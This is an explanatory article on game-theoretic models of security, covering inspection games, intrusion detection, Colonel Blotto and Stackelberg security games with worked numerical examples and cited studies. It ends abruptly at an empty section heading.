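# Game-theoretic models of security: how attackers and defenders interact, alone and in groups

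## How is a security problem turned into a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Security fits this description because the value of a patrol depends on where the burglar goes, and the burglar picks a street with the patrol in mind. Since the late 1990s, researchers in computer science and operations research have built many models of security as a game. In each, a defender protects a system or a set of targets, an attacker tries to compromise it, and the modeller works out what each should do given that the other is also thinking strategically. Many of the models concern computer networks. Others were first developed for airport patrols or arms treaties and were later applied to networks.

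### Attackers and accidents

Long before anyone applied game theory to security, engineers used probabilistic risk assessment, which assigns a probability to each thing that could go wrong and weighs it by the damage. Applied to terrorism, the method defines risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, times the consequences of success. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that experts cannot estimate the first factor as they would the frequency of earthquakes, because the attacker may decide whether to attack after learning what the experts think.

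Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. He carries out the middle one, so the two attacks ranked most likely now have probability zero. If the attacker instead has no idea which attack would work and copies whichever one the experts judge most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even a randomly generated one.

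Even if the defender keeps the ranking secret, it can lead to a poor use of the budget. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can strike one of two ports. Both sides believe that an attack would succeed with probability 0.3 at port A and 0.6 at port B. A successful attack kills a million people at an undefended port and 100,000 at a heavily defended one. If the defender splits the budget between the ports, a successful attack kills 200,000 at either. Under the standard analysis, the defender expects an attack on B and spends the whole budget there. Now suppose the attacker can scout B first and learn for certain whether an attack there would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker strikes B. Otherwise the attacker strikes A. Defending only B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000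 = 576,000.

The difference is modest, and Brown and Cox grant that it disappears if scouting can shift the odds only a little, because B then remains the better bet whatever the attacker learns. They were responding to Ezell and colleagues, whom Rios and Rios Insua list among the defenders of the traditional methods. Brown and Cox's examples show that nobody can assign a probability to an attack without some theory of how the attacker decides, but they don't prove the traditional methods useless.

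In *Game Theory and Network Security*, Hespanha describes fault tolerance as a game against chance and security as a game against an adversary. The internet's designers made it tolerate faults, so when a switch fails, neighbouring switches stop receiving its signals and send traffic another way. Hespanha points out that an intruder who takes over a switch can keep it responding to those neighbours while it forwards no data. An accident would almost never produce that combination, so nobody had designed against it.

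### The parts of a game

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, which *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) writes as benefit minus cost. For networks, *Information Security Games* (Galinkin, 2021) adds the state of every machine. In its example, three computers and a router sit behind a gateway, each either online or offline, and the attacker tries to knock them off the network. If any machine goes down, the attacker scores 1 and the defender −1. If all stay up, the attacker scores −1 and the defender 1. The model leaves out everything else about the network, and deciding what to leave out takes a good deal of judgement. For example, these scores treat losing the router as no worse than losing one computer, which may not be true of a real network.

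Galinkin's example is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain exactly equals the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the two can differ. For example, criminals who encrypt a hospital's files but never collect the ransom cost the hospital a lot of money and earn nothing. In *Challenges in Applying Game Theory to the Domain of Information Warfare*, Hamilton, Miller and colleagues reject the zero-sum assumption for computer conflict, arguing that an opponent probably has different priorities and may not know the network well enough to judge how the attack is going. Modellers often keep the assumption anyway because zero-sum games are much easier to solve.

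A pure strategy is a complete plan of play with nothing left to chance; in a game of one move it is just the move. A mixed strategy is a choice among pure strategies made at random with fixed probabilities, and a player who uses one cares about the average payoff. A best response is the strategy that pays a player most, given what the others are doing. When every player is making a best response to the rest, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, from which no single player gains by changing only their own. For a defender with payoff *u* and an attacker with payoff *v*, strategies *d* and *a* are in equilibrium if

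u(d, a) ≥ u(d′, a) for every other defence d′, and v(d, a) ≥ v(d, a′) for every other attack a′.

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can randomize among their pure strategies.

An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity*, Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues (2019) give two suspects payoffs of 3 each if both stay silent and 1 each if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying silent.

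### One guard, two targets

Suppose a defender has two targets but only one guard, who can protect one target at a time. Target A is worth 10 to the attacker and target B is worth 5, but the attacker gains nothing from attacking a guarded target. The defender and attacker each choose a target at the same time. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so a single number describes each outcome.

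| Attacker's gain | Guard at A | Guard at B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on A | 0 | 10 |
| Attack on B | 5 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the guard stands at A, the attacker prefers B. The guard would then rather be at B, which makes the attacker prefer A, and the cycle repeats. An attacker who has noticed that the guard always stands at the same place takes 5 every time if that place is A and 10 if it is B.

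Now let the guard choose A with probability *p*. An attack on A pays only when the guard is at B, so it yields 10(1 − p) on average, and an attack on B yields 5p. The attacker will go for whichever is larger. The guard therefore wants the larger of the two to be as small as possible, and since one falls as the other rises, that happens where they are equal:

10(1 − p) = 5p, which gives p = 2/3.

Either attack then yields 10/3, or about 3.33, and no mixture of the two yields more. The guard could roll a die each morning and go to A on a roll of one to four. The attacker can know this rule as long as the day's roll stays secret. If the guard tossed a fair coin instead, A would be open half the time, and an attacker who went there would collect 5 on average, as much as the attacker could get if the guard always stayed at A.

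The attacker chooses *q*, the probability of striking A, in the same way. The attacker's average gain is 5(1 − *q*) when the guard is at A and 10*q* when the guard is at B. These are equal at *q* = 1/3, where the gain is again 10/3. The attacker strikes B, the less valuable target, two times in three because the guard is more often at A.

The guard considers the attacker's most damaging reply to each strategy and chooses the strategy that keeps this damage smallest. This reasoning is called minimax. With fixed choices only, the guard can be sure of losing no more than 5, while the attacker cannot guarantee any gain. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing closes this gap in every finite zero-sum game between two players. The smallest average loss the defender can guarantee then equals the largest average gain the attacker can guarantee. In this game, both are 10/3.

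Randomizing makes sense against an attacker but not against an accident. If the threat is instead a fire that is equally likely to break out at A or at B, a guard who always stands at A loses 2.5 on average, while one who follows the die still loses 10/3. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) derives a similar contrast for a defender dividing a limited budget among many sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it so as to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. Neither policy matches the common practice of proportional allocation. The guard's 2/3 at A does equal A's share of the total value, but that works only with two targets. With a third target worth 5, a guard who divides the time in proportion to value (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) loses 5 on average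 if the attacker strikes A, whereas a split of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 loses only 4 on average whichever target is attacked.

Suppose also that each attack costs the attacker 4. An attacker facing the die can still attack but expects to lose by it, and so does better not to, whereas a guard who always stays at A lets the attacker make a profit of 1 at B. *Game Theory Meets Network Security* (Zhu and Rass, 2018) defines security in this economic sense, as the point at which attacking becomes more expensive than not attacking.

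### What the players know

Both players in the guard's game know the table, but real defenders often do not. They can lack information in two ways that are easy to confuse because of the theory's terms.

A game has *complete* information when every player knows all the players' options and payoffs. A hospital has incomplete information if it has found an intruder in its network but cannot tell whether the intruder wants patient records or a ransom. Modellers represent this uncertainty by giving the attacker a type, meaning private characteristics such as aims or skill. The defender knows only how likely each type is, which makes the model a Bayesian game.

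Information is *perfect* when everyone sees the moves made so far and the current state. A hospital that knows the gang wants a ransom, but not which machines it has infected, has complete but imperfect information. Attackers also have imperfect information, since they seldom know the full layout of the network they have entered. Galinkin compares complete but imperfect information to poker, where players know what every hand is worth but cannot see one another's cards. Galinkin also uses the railway board game Ticket to Ride, where players see every move but not the routes their rivals are trying to complete.

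Papers differ on what counts as perfect information. Galinkin treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as a game of perfect information because both suspects know the situation they are in. Iqbal and colleagues follow the more common convention, under which simultaneous moves make information imperfect because neither player sees the other's move before choosing. Under that convention, the guard's game has complete but imperfect information.

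### Alone or in coalition

In all these games each player chooses alone. Game theorists call such games non-cooperative, meaning that the players cannot make binding agreements, whether or not they are hostile to one another. In a cooperative game, players can make binding agreements and may also pay one another for help. The analysis then shifts from what each individual does to what each group could obtain.

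Iqbal and colleagues give an example with three players, each of whom picks the number 1 or 2. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays one unit to each of the other two. When everyone picks at random, each player's average gain is zero. But two players can form a coalition, a group that acts together and divides what it gains, and agree to always pick the same number, chosen by a coin toss. Half the time all three match, and half the time the outsider pays 2, so the pair gains 1 on average and the outsider loses 1. The pair's average gain of 1 is the value of the coalition, the most it can obtain by acting together. The core (the divisions that no subgroup would do better by leaving) and the Shapley value (a payment for each member's average contribution) are different ways to decide how the pair should share it.

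### From arms control to computer networks

Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the founding book of modern game theory in 1944, and many of its early applications were military. One was the allocation of forces, as in the Colonel Blotto game, where two commanders each divide their forces among several positions without seeing the other's division. Work on military games continued for decades. In *Colonel Richard's Game*, Grometstein (1989) was still finding exact solutions for a commander who fires missiles at a defended base.

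Another was inspection. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. Ordinary sampling theory did not help, because the inspected party might tamper with the population from which the inspector draws the sample. According to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, the focus of this research changed with the treaties, from the test ban in the 1960s to the accounting of nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then, after 1985, to agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. By the time of the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the research had spread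 to auditing and environmental surveillance.

Galinkin traces the application of game theory to information security back to Syverson (1997), in *A different look at secure distributed computation*. Syverson described friendly and hostile computers as competing, interwoven networks, and suggested using game theory to reason about their goals and risks. A few years later, Hamilton and colleagues took chess programs as their model, but acknowledged that the comparison fits badly. An attacker can make several moves at once, or wait a month before making one. New moves become available mid-game when somebody discovers a new technique, and a move may take an unknown time to complete or fail to do what the attacker intended. There was also no library of master games for a program to learn from.

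A decade later, Manshaei and colleagues sorted the growing literature into six groups by security problem, from radio jamming to cryptography, and noted the kind of game researchers chose for each. Researchers usually modeled jamming as a zero-sum game and intrusion detection as a stochastic game, in which the probabilities of moving between states depend on both players' actions. Most of the games had one attacker and one defender.

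Galinkin sorts a smaller set of papers by what the players know.

| | Perfect information | Imperfect information |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete information** | The defender knows the attacker's aims and which machines are infected: 3 papers | The defender knows the aims but is unsure of the state of the network: 5 papers |
| **Incomplete information** | The defender sees the state of the network but does not know the aims: 1 paper | The defender is unsure of both: 3 papers |

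Twelve papers are too few for statistics, but eight of them assume imperfect information, which is realistic because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is malicious. There was no consensus on whether to assume complete information, though Galinkin saw a recent shift towards incomplete information and Bayesian games. Only one of the papers considered coalitions, and Galinkin found hardly any tests of the models against real or simulated attackers.

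The guard's game leaves out many features of real security problems, and a modeller has to decide which to include. The attacker may watch the guard for a month before choosing a day, which makes it a Stackelberg game, where one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. Rolling the die still works as well as before, because its odds already allow for an attacker who knows them, but if the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites, moving first can change what the guard should do. The guard may not know what B is worth to this particular attacker. The attack may take a dozen steps, or may have succeeded last week without anyone noticing. Two attackers may strike A and B on the same night, in which case the guard should stand at A and accept the loss of 5 rather than roll the die. A second guard, employed by someone else, may leave the work to the first. The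 attacker may also misjudge the odds. A guard who rolls the die loses 10/3 on average even against an attacker who makes this mistake, but one who knew what the mistake was could do better.

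## What happens when both sides choose at the same time?

In the guard's game, an attack was certain and only the target was unknown, but often the defender doesn't know whether anyone will attack at all. A company can read its login records for signs of an intruder, but that takes staff time, and on most days there is nothing to find. If intruders learn that nobody reads the records, they attack more often. The company decides whether to look and the intruder decides whether to attack, each without knowing the other's choice. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

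### The inspection game

Suppose an attacker gains *G* from an attack on a day without an inspection and loses *P* if an inspection catches it. The defender pays *c* for each inspection and loses *L* from each attack on a day without one. For simplicity, an inspection always catches the attacker and prevents all the damage.

| Attacker's payoff, defender's payoff | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
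| **Attack** | −P, −c | G, −L |
| **No attack** | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

If an inspection costs less than an attack (c < L), one side can always do better by switching its choice, as in the guard's game, so the only equilibrium is again mixed.

Let the defender inspect with probability *y*. An attack then yields (1 − y)G − yP on average, and staying away yields nothing. The two are equal when

y = G/(G + P).

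Let the attacker attack with probability *a*. An inspection costs the defender *c* whatever the attacker does, while not inspecting costs *aL* on average. These are equal when

a = c/L.

With G = 4, P = 6, c = 1 and L = 10, the defender inspects 40% of the time and the attacker attacks 10% of the time. The attacker breaks even, and the defender loses 1 a day on average.

Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, because a player randomizes only when both options are equally good for that player. The inspection rate must make attacking and staying away equally good for the attacker, so the attacker's payoffs determine it. Likewise, the attack rate must make inspecting and not inspecting equally good for the defender, so it depends on the defender's payoffs.

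### Doubling the penalty

If a court doubles the penalty to 12, the inspection rate falls to 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25. The attack rate stays at 0.1 because it equals c/L, which doesn't depend on *P*.

Suppose the defender at first keeps inspecting 40% of the time. An attack now loses 2.4 on average (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 12), so the attacks stop. With no attacks, the defender has no reason to pay for inspections and cuts them back. Once inspections drop below 25%, attacking becomes profitable again. The two sides return to balance only when the attack rate makes inspecting just worth its cost, and that rate is still 10%.

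The defender gains nothing from the harsher penalty. Before the change, it spent 0.4 a day on inspections and lost 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.6 to the attacks it missed. Afterwards it spends 0.25 and loses 0.75, so the total is still 1, but more attacks succeed. Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about criminals and the police, against economists who assumed that criminals weigh their gain against a fixed chance of punishment. Cheaper inspection does lower the attack rate. If new software halves *c*, the attack rate halves to 5% and the inspection rate stays the same.

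The result holds only if the defender is free to inspect less often. If a regulator requires inspections on exactly 30% of days, an attack earns 1 on average under the old penalty and loses 0.8 under the new one, so doubling the penalty stops the attacks. The result also requires that the penalty not affect the defender's payoffs. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the payoffs are not independent, and names tax evasion as a clear case. If the defender in the example keeps the penalty, as a tax office might, the attack rate becomes c/(L + P), and doubling the penalty lowers it from 1/16 to 1/22.

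It is also unclear how anyone would arrive at these rates, since an indifferent attacker has no particular reason to attack exactly one day in ten. One answer is to read the 10% as the share of a large population who attack, with people copying whatever has lately worked for others. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) analysed this version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. In an infinitely large population, the rates of crime and inspection circle the equilibrium forever. In a finite one, chance eventually leads to everybody offending or nobody offending, and it stays that way because there is no other behaviour left to copy. Crime was more likely to die out when the penalty was either high or barely larger than the gain from the crime than when it was in between. Where inspectors were very scarce, the penalty again made no difference, and the outcome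 depended on how common crime was at the start. Surprisingly, crime that started out rare took over, apparently because the few inspectors found nothing worth inspecting and stopped.

People in laboratory experiments did not behave quite as the equilibrium predicts either. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested it on 196 people in Leipzig. Half could steal 5 points from one another, and the other half could spend 5 points to inspect someone and earn 10 for catching a thief. The penalty for getting caught was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In equilibrium, the harsher penalty reduces inspections from 83% to 20%, and people still steal half the time. In the experiment, both theft and inspections fell. Inspections fell by less than predicted, so thieves facing the harsh penalty were inspected more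 often than in equilibrium, and they stole less. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, instead raised the reward for inspectors, in an experiment with 200 people. Crime fell, as predicted, but inspections rose, although the theory predicts no change. People evidently respond to their own incentives as well as to their opponents'. A harsher penalty can therefore deter more than the equilibrium implies, though a drop in inspections still offsets some of its effect.

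### Adding an alarm

Most companies use an intrusion detection system instead of reading all their records by hand. This program monitors network traffic and user records and raises an alarm when something looks suspicious. A person then investigates. The program misses some intruders and flags some innocent users.

*Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) compares a firm that has a detection system with one that relies on manual checks alone. Without the system, the equilibrium is that of the inspection game, adjusted for checks that sometimes fail and for damage the firm cannot undo. Adding the system reduces the firm's losses or leaves them unchanged for most combinations of costs and payoffs, but for some it increases hacking and makes the firm worse off.

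An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A break-in does 12.5 of damage. Checking a user costs 1, always detects a hacker and recovers 10 of the damage, so a check is worth its cost only if the user has at least a 10% chance of being a hacker. Without an alarm, 10% of users therefore hack in equilibrium, and the firm loses 1.25 per user. The firm then installs an alarm that flags 80% of hackers and 10% of other users.

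Suppose a 40% chance of being checked is enough to deter hackers. The firm can achieve that by checking half of the flagged users and nobody else. Hacking falls to 1.4% of users, because even at that low rate one flagged user in ten is a hacker. The firm's loss, excluding the price of the system, falls to 0.17.

If the penalty is so light that only a 90% chance of a check deters anyone, the firm's loss instead rises to 1.83. Checking every flagged user catches only 80% of hackers, so the firm must also check half of the unflagged users. Those extra checks are worth the money only if one in ten unflagged users is a hacker. Since unflagged users are less likely to be hackers than users overall, this requires a third of all users to be hacking.

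Better systems make this outcome rarer. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* shows that a system deters hackers if its detection rate is above a critical level, but encourages them if the rate is below it. That level depends on what the hacker stands to gain and lose. A firm that sets up the system to suit the hackers it faces is never worse off for having it. In the example, the firm could set the program to flag people more readily, so that it flags 95% of hackers and 40% of everyone else. Hacking would then fall to about 4.5%, despite the false alarms.

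Choosing that setting requires some knowledge of what the hackers want. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that firms usually lose less if they choose their settings by game theory than by decision theory, which treats the probability of an attack as fixed. They acknowledge that hackers' payoffs are hard to estimate and the probability of an attack is easier. But Brown and Cox's objection to risk assessment applies to that probability too, since the amount of hacking depends on the setting.

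On a large network, the attacker and defender have far too many options to list. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who places sensors along the links of a site, within limits on money, computing capacity and false alarms, and an attacker who picks routes to one or more targets. Lin and colleagues therefore start from a small game with a few promising sensor layouts and routes, and add others as they prove useful. On networks small enough to solve in full, the defender's payoff differed from the exact answer by about 0.5% on average.

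### Colonel Blotto

The Colonel Blotto game is the standard model of how a defender with many servers decides how much to spend on each. In the game, two commanders divide their forces among several positions. Here, the forces are budgets *X* and *Y*, and the positions are *n* contests, one for each server. The side that spends more on a contest wins its whole value, and each side tries to win as much total value as it can.

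When opponents are well matched, no fixed division of the budget is safe. If a defender spreads 6 units evenly over three servers, an attacker with 6 units can put 3 on each of two servers and take both. Each side therefore has to randomize, which is hard because the amounts must add up to the budget every time. According to a review of the field, *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), the mathematician Émile Borel posed the game in 1921 and solved it for equal budgets and three equal contests. Gross and Wagner solved the case of two contests in 1950. There was little further progress until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and any number of equal contests.

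Much of the work since then uses a variant called General Lotto, in which a side's spending has to match its budget only on average. This suits a security team that can work overtime one week and make up for it the next, and suits a company with a fixed number of sensors less well. It makes the mathematics much easier, because a large amount in one contest no longer forces a small amount in another. If *X* is no larger than *Y*, the equilibrium shares of the total value are

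X/(2Y) for the weaker side and 1 − X/(2Y) for the stronger side.

Suppose a defender has 20 staff hours to protect ten equally valuable servers and an attacker has 50. In equilibrium, the defender keeps 20/100 of the value, or two servers on average. The attacker draws the hours for each server uniformly at random between 0 and 10, averaging 5, so a server that gets *x* hours of defence, up to 10, is safe with probability x/10. The defender has 2 hours per server on average, so it expects to keep 20% of the servers however it divides its time, as long as none gets more than 10 hours.

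How the defender divides its hours still matters, because the attacker might guess the division. If the defender gave every server exactly 2 hours, an attacker who spent slightly more than 2 on each would take all ten. In equilibrium, the defender therefore leaves each server undefended with probability 0.6, and otherwise draws that server's hours from the same distribution between 0 and 10 that the attacker uses. The attacker then cannot take more than 80% of the servers on average.

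The weaker side's share grows in proportion to its budget, so a defender with 40 hours would save four servers. The stronger side gains less from each additional hour. If the attacker doubled its 50 hours to 100, its share would rise only from 80% to 90%. In General Lotto, the shares don't depend on the number of servers or on how the total value is spread among them, but in the original game they can. When all contests have equal value, the two games give the same shares whenever X/Y is at least 2/n. In the example X/Y is 0.4 and 2/n is 0.2, so the defender would keep two servers under strict budgets as well. With only three servers, it would keep less than a fifth of the value under strict budgets, because they give the weaker side less room to vary how it uses its hours.

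### Newer versions of Blotto

An intruder often needs only one way in. In the weakest-link version that Paarporn and Marden describe, the defender succeeds only by holding all *n* servers. If *X* is less than *nY*, the defender's chance of success is X/(2nY), which is 2% for the same ten servers and budgets. The attacker puts everything into one server chosen at random, while the defender has to put the same amount into each of the ten, so the attacked server in effect has 2 hours of defence against 50 hours of attack. The defender would need 500 hours for an even chance. The model assumes that all servers are equally good entry points, which makes it a worst case for networks where some machines give an intruder no further access.

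In another version, the defender places some resources in advance, where the attacker can see them. The defender does best to place them in proportion to the value of each contest, although that rule worked badly for the guard with three targets. Resources placed in advance are worth less than those the defender can still move. If the defender in the example commits 10 of its 20 hours in advance, its share falls from 20% to 12.5%. If it commits all 20, it keeps nothing, because the attacker knows exactly how much it takes to win each server and has enough resources to win them all.

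Other versions change what counts as winning. Under one rule, a side that spends *x* against an opponent's *y* gets the fraction x/(x + y) of a contest, which fits investments where a little more money buys a little more safety. In network versions, the defender may need to hold one unbroken path from a source to a destination. Still other versions let two players ally against an opponent they share.

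Paarporn and Marden list published models of phishing, radio jamming, malware hidden on low-power devices, long-running intrusions and the protection of sensors in connected infrastructure, but they report no field trials of these models. The original game still lacks a general solution for unequal budgets and contests of arbitrary value. The standard model also assumes that each side knows the other's budget and that both agree on what every contest is worth. In practice, a company will rarely know how many staff hours a criminal gang has.

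### Where simultaneous play falls short

In a zero-sum game like Blotto, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, and a defender can pick any of them. In a general-sum game, payoffs can differ between equilibria, so it can matter which one each side plays for. Suppose a gang has locked a company's files, which are worth 10 to the company. The gang chooses whether to demand 3 or 8, while the company chooses whether to set its negotiator's limit at 3 or 8. If the demand is within the limit, the company pays it. Otherwise the gang gets nothing and the company loses the files. A demand of 3 with a limit of 3 is an equilibrium, and so is a demand of 8 with a limit of 8. The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other. If the gang demands 8 and the company sets a limit of 3, the gang gets nothing and the company loses 10.

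Simultaneous play also assumes that neither side sees what the other has done. Manshaei and colleagues consider this reasonable when a jammer and a radio operator are both actively choosing, but prefer a Stackelberg model when one side only reacts to the other. Many attackers study a network before attacking it, and what they see can hurt the defender. In the smallest example from Lin and colleagues, a single perfect sensor covers one of two routes. The defender breaks even if the attacker cannot see the sensor and tries both routes, but loses if the attacker can see it and uses only the uncovered route. In an inspection game, though, it can help the defender if the attacker knows the odds of inspection. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that an inspector can commit in advance to the same random schedule as in the simultaneous game, and the other side then obeys the rules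 for as long as inspections remain.

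## What does a defender gain by committing first?

An inspector can announce the odds of an inspection without losing anything. In many other games, a defender does better by letting the attacker learn its odds than by hiding them. In 1934, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the advantage of moving first, using the example of a firm that sets its output before its rival does. In Stackelberg games, the leader commits first, and the follower observes the commitment and responds. Researchers usually treat the defender as the leader because patrols go on day after day and an attacker can study them before striking.

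### The value of commitment

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains the advantage with a small game that has become the standard example.

| Leader's payoff, follower's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader picks Up, which gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and picks Left. Up and Left is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 1.

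If the leader can commit to Down, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2. If the leader only announced Down, the follower would expect a switch back to Up to get 3, and so would still pick Left. The commitment has to be binding, and the follower has to see it before choosing.

The leader can do better still with a mixed strategy. If it plays Up with probability *p*, the follower gets *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, and so prefers Right as long as *p* is below one half. The leader then gets

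3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

With p = 0.49 that is 2.49. With p = 0.5 it is 2.5, provided the follower, who is now indifferent, still picks Right.

The follower must know the odds of the leader's random choice but not its outcome. If the leader tossed a coin and the follower saw how it landed, the follower would answer Up with Left and Down with Right. The leader would then average 1.5, less than it gets by always playing Down.

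Commitment brings no such gain in a zero-sum game, where, as Conitzer points out, the best mixed strategy to commit to is the minimax strategy. Committing to a fixed action can leave the leader worse off. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who announces "rock" loses to an opponent who plays paper. Committing to the best mixed strategy never hurts, because the leader could always commit to its Nash strategy and do no worse than before. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that the leader also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, a more general arrangement in which a mediator privately advises each player what to do.

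### Who wins a tie

The figure of 2.5 depends on what the follower does when Left and Right are equally good. Most of the literature assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. Under that assumption, the leader's best commitment and the follower's response form a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In symbols, the leader chooses the mixed strategy *x* that maximizes

u(x, b(x)),

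where *u* is the leader's payoff and b(x) is the follower's best response to *x*, with ties going to the leader.

Without this assumption, the leader in the example has no best strategy, because 0.499 beats 0.49, 0.4999 beats 0.499, and so on. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower instead breaks ties against the leader, but some games have no such equilibrium.

The defender usually doesn't need the attacker to break ties in its favour, because a slight shift in the odds makes the attacker strictly prefer the response that the defender wants. In the example, playing Up 49.9% of the time lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.001. But no such shift works if one patrol always protects two warehouses together and the attacker gains exactly as much from either. Any change to the patrol affects both equally, so the defender cannot steer the attacker towards the less damaging target. In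 *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), von Stengel and Zamir showed that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form a range in games with ties that the leader cannot break, and a single number in games without them.

### The security game

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gave the Stackelberg security game the compact form that later work has mostly followed. The defender has too few guards to protect every target. The attacker learns each target's coverage, the probability that it is protected at the moment of attack, and then attacks one target. The attacker does not learn where the guards are on the day.

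Each target has four payoffs: one for each side if the attack meets a guard, and one for each side if it doesn't. The defender prefers that the attacked target have a guard, and the attacker prefers that it not. Nothing else counts, so it makes no difference whether the other targets had guards. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker gets 30 from an unprotected target and −10 from a protected one. At coverage *c* an attack there yields

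30(1 − c) − 10c = 30 − 40c,

which falls to zero when the guard is present 75% of the time. A modeller can let the attacker stay at home by adding a dummy target that pays nothing.

The survey *Stackelberg Security Games*, by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, works out a case with two guards and four targets.

| Target | Defender's payoff with guard, without | Attacker's payoff with guard, without | Best coverage |
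|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −1, −2 | −4, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0, −3 | −4, 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | −2, −10 | −5, 10 | 2/3 |

At this coverage, the attacker's expected payoff is zero at every target, but the defender loses 0.5 if the attacker chooses target 1 and about 4.67 if the attacker chooses target 4. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker chooses target 1. The defender can induce that choice by guarding target 1 slightly less than half the time.

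### Finding the best coverage

The difficulty in computing a commitment is that the defender's best odds depend on the attacker's response, which depends on the odds. The usual way out is to take the possible responses one at a time. For each target *t*, the defender asks how well it could do if the attacker were to choose *t*, using only coverage that really does make *t* the attacker's best choice:

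maximize the defender's payoff from an attack on *t*, subject to

- the attacker getting at least as much from *t* as from any other target;
- each coverage lying between 0 and 1;
- the coverages adding up to no more than the number of guards.

This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. The defender solves one for each target and keeps the best answer. The two-by-two game needs two programs. Left is a best response only if the leader plays Up at least half the time, which earns the leader at most 1. Right is a best response only if the leader plays Up at most half the time, which earns the leader at most 2.5. The leader therefore commits to playing Up and Down equally often.

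In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) merged these programs into one. The merged program was usually much faster with 50 strategies on each side, though early tests suggested that it performs less well on larger games.

When every guard can protect any one target, Kiekintveld and colleagues have a quicker method that needs no linear program. It first adds coverage to the target the attacker values most, until that target is no more attractive than the second. It then adds coverage to both, keeping them equally attractive, until they are only as attractive as the third, and continues this way until no guards are left. It also stops if a target reaches full coverage, because that target's value to the attacker can't fall any further.

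Suppose there is one guard, and three targets worth 10, 8 and 5 to the attacker if unprotected and nothing if protected. Guarding A 20% of the time brings it down to 8, level with B. Raising the coverage of A to 50% and of B to 37.5% brings both down to 5, level with C. That uses 87.5% of the guard's time, and the method spreads the remaining 12.5% over all three. If each target ends up paying the attacker *x*, their coverages are 1 − x/10, 1 − x/8 and 1 − x/5, and these must add up to 1:

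3 − x(1/10 + 1/8 + 1/5) = 1, which gives x = 2/0.425 ≈ 4.71.

The guard is at A about 53% of the time, at B 41% and at C 6%. If C were worth only 4, the guard would never go there, because the attacker could still expect to gain 4.44 by attacking either A or B.

The defender's losses affect only which of the equally attractive targets the defender wants the attacker to choose, not the calculation itself. Suppose the defender loses 20 from an unguarded attack on A, 5 from one on B and 1 from one on C. If the attacker can see the odds that each target is guarded, the defender guards C slightly less, the attacker chooses C, and the defender loses about 0.94 on average.

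If the attacker cannot see the odds, the defender's coverage in equilibrium is the same, but the attacker has to randomize, striking A 4% of the time, B 16% and C 80%. Only these odds make the guard equally useful at every target (0.04 × 20 = 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 × 1). The defender then loses 1.6 on average. Being watched reduces that loss by 0.66, with almost no change in what the guard does.

### When the Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy

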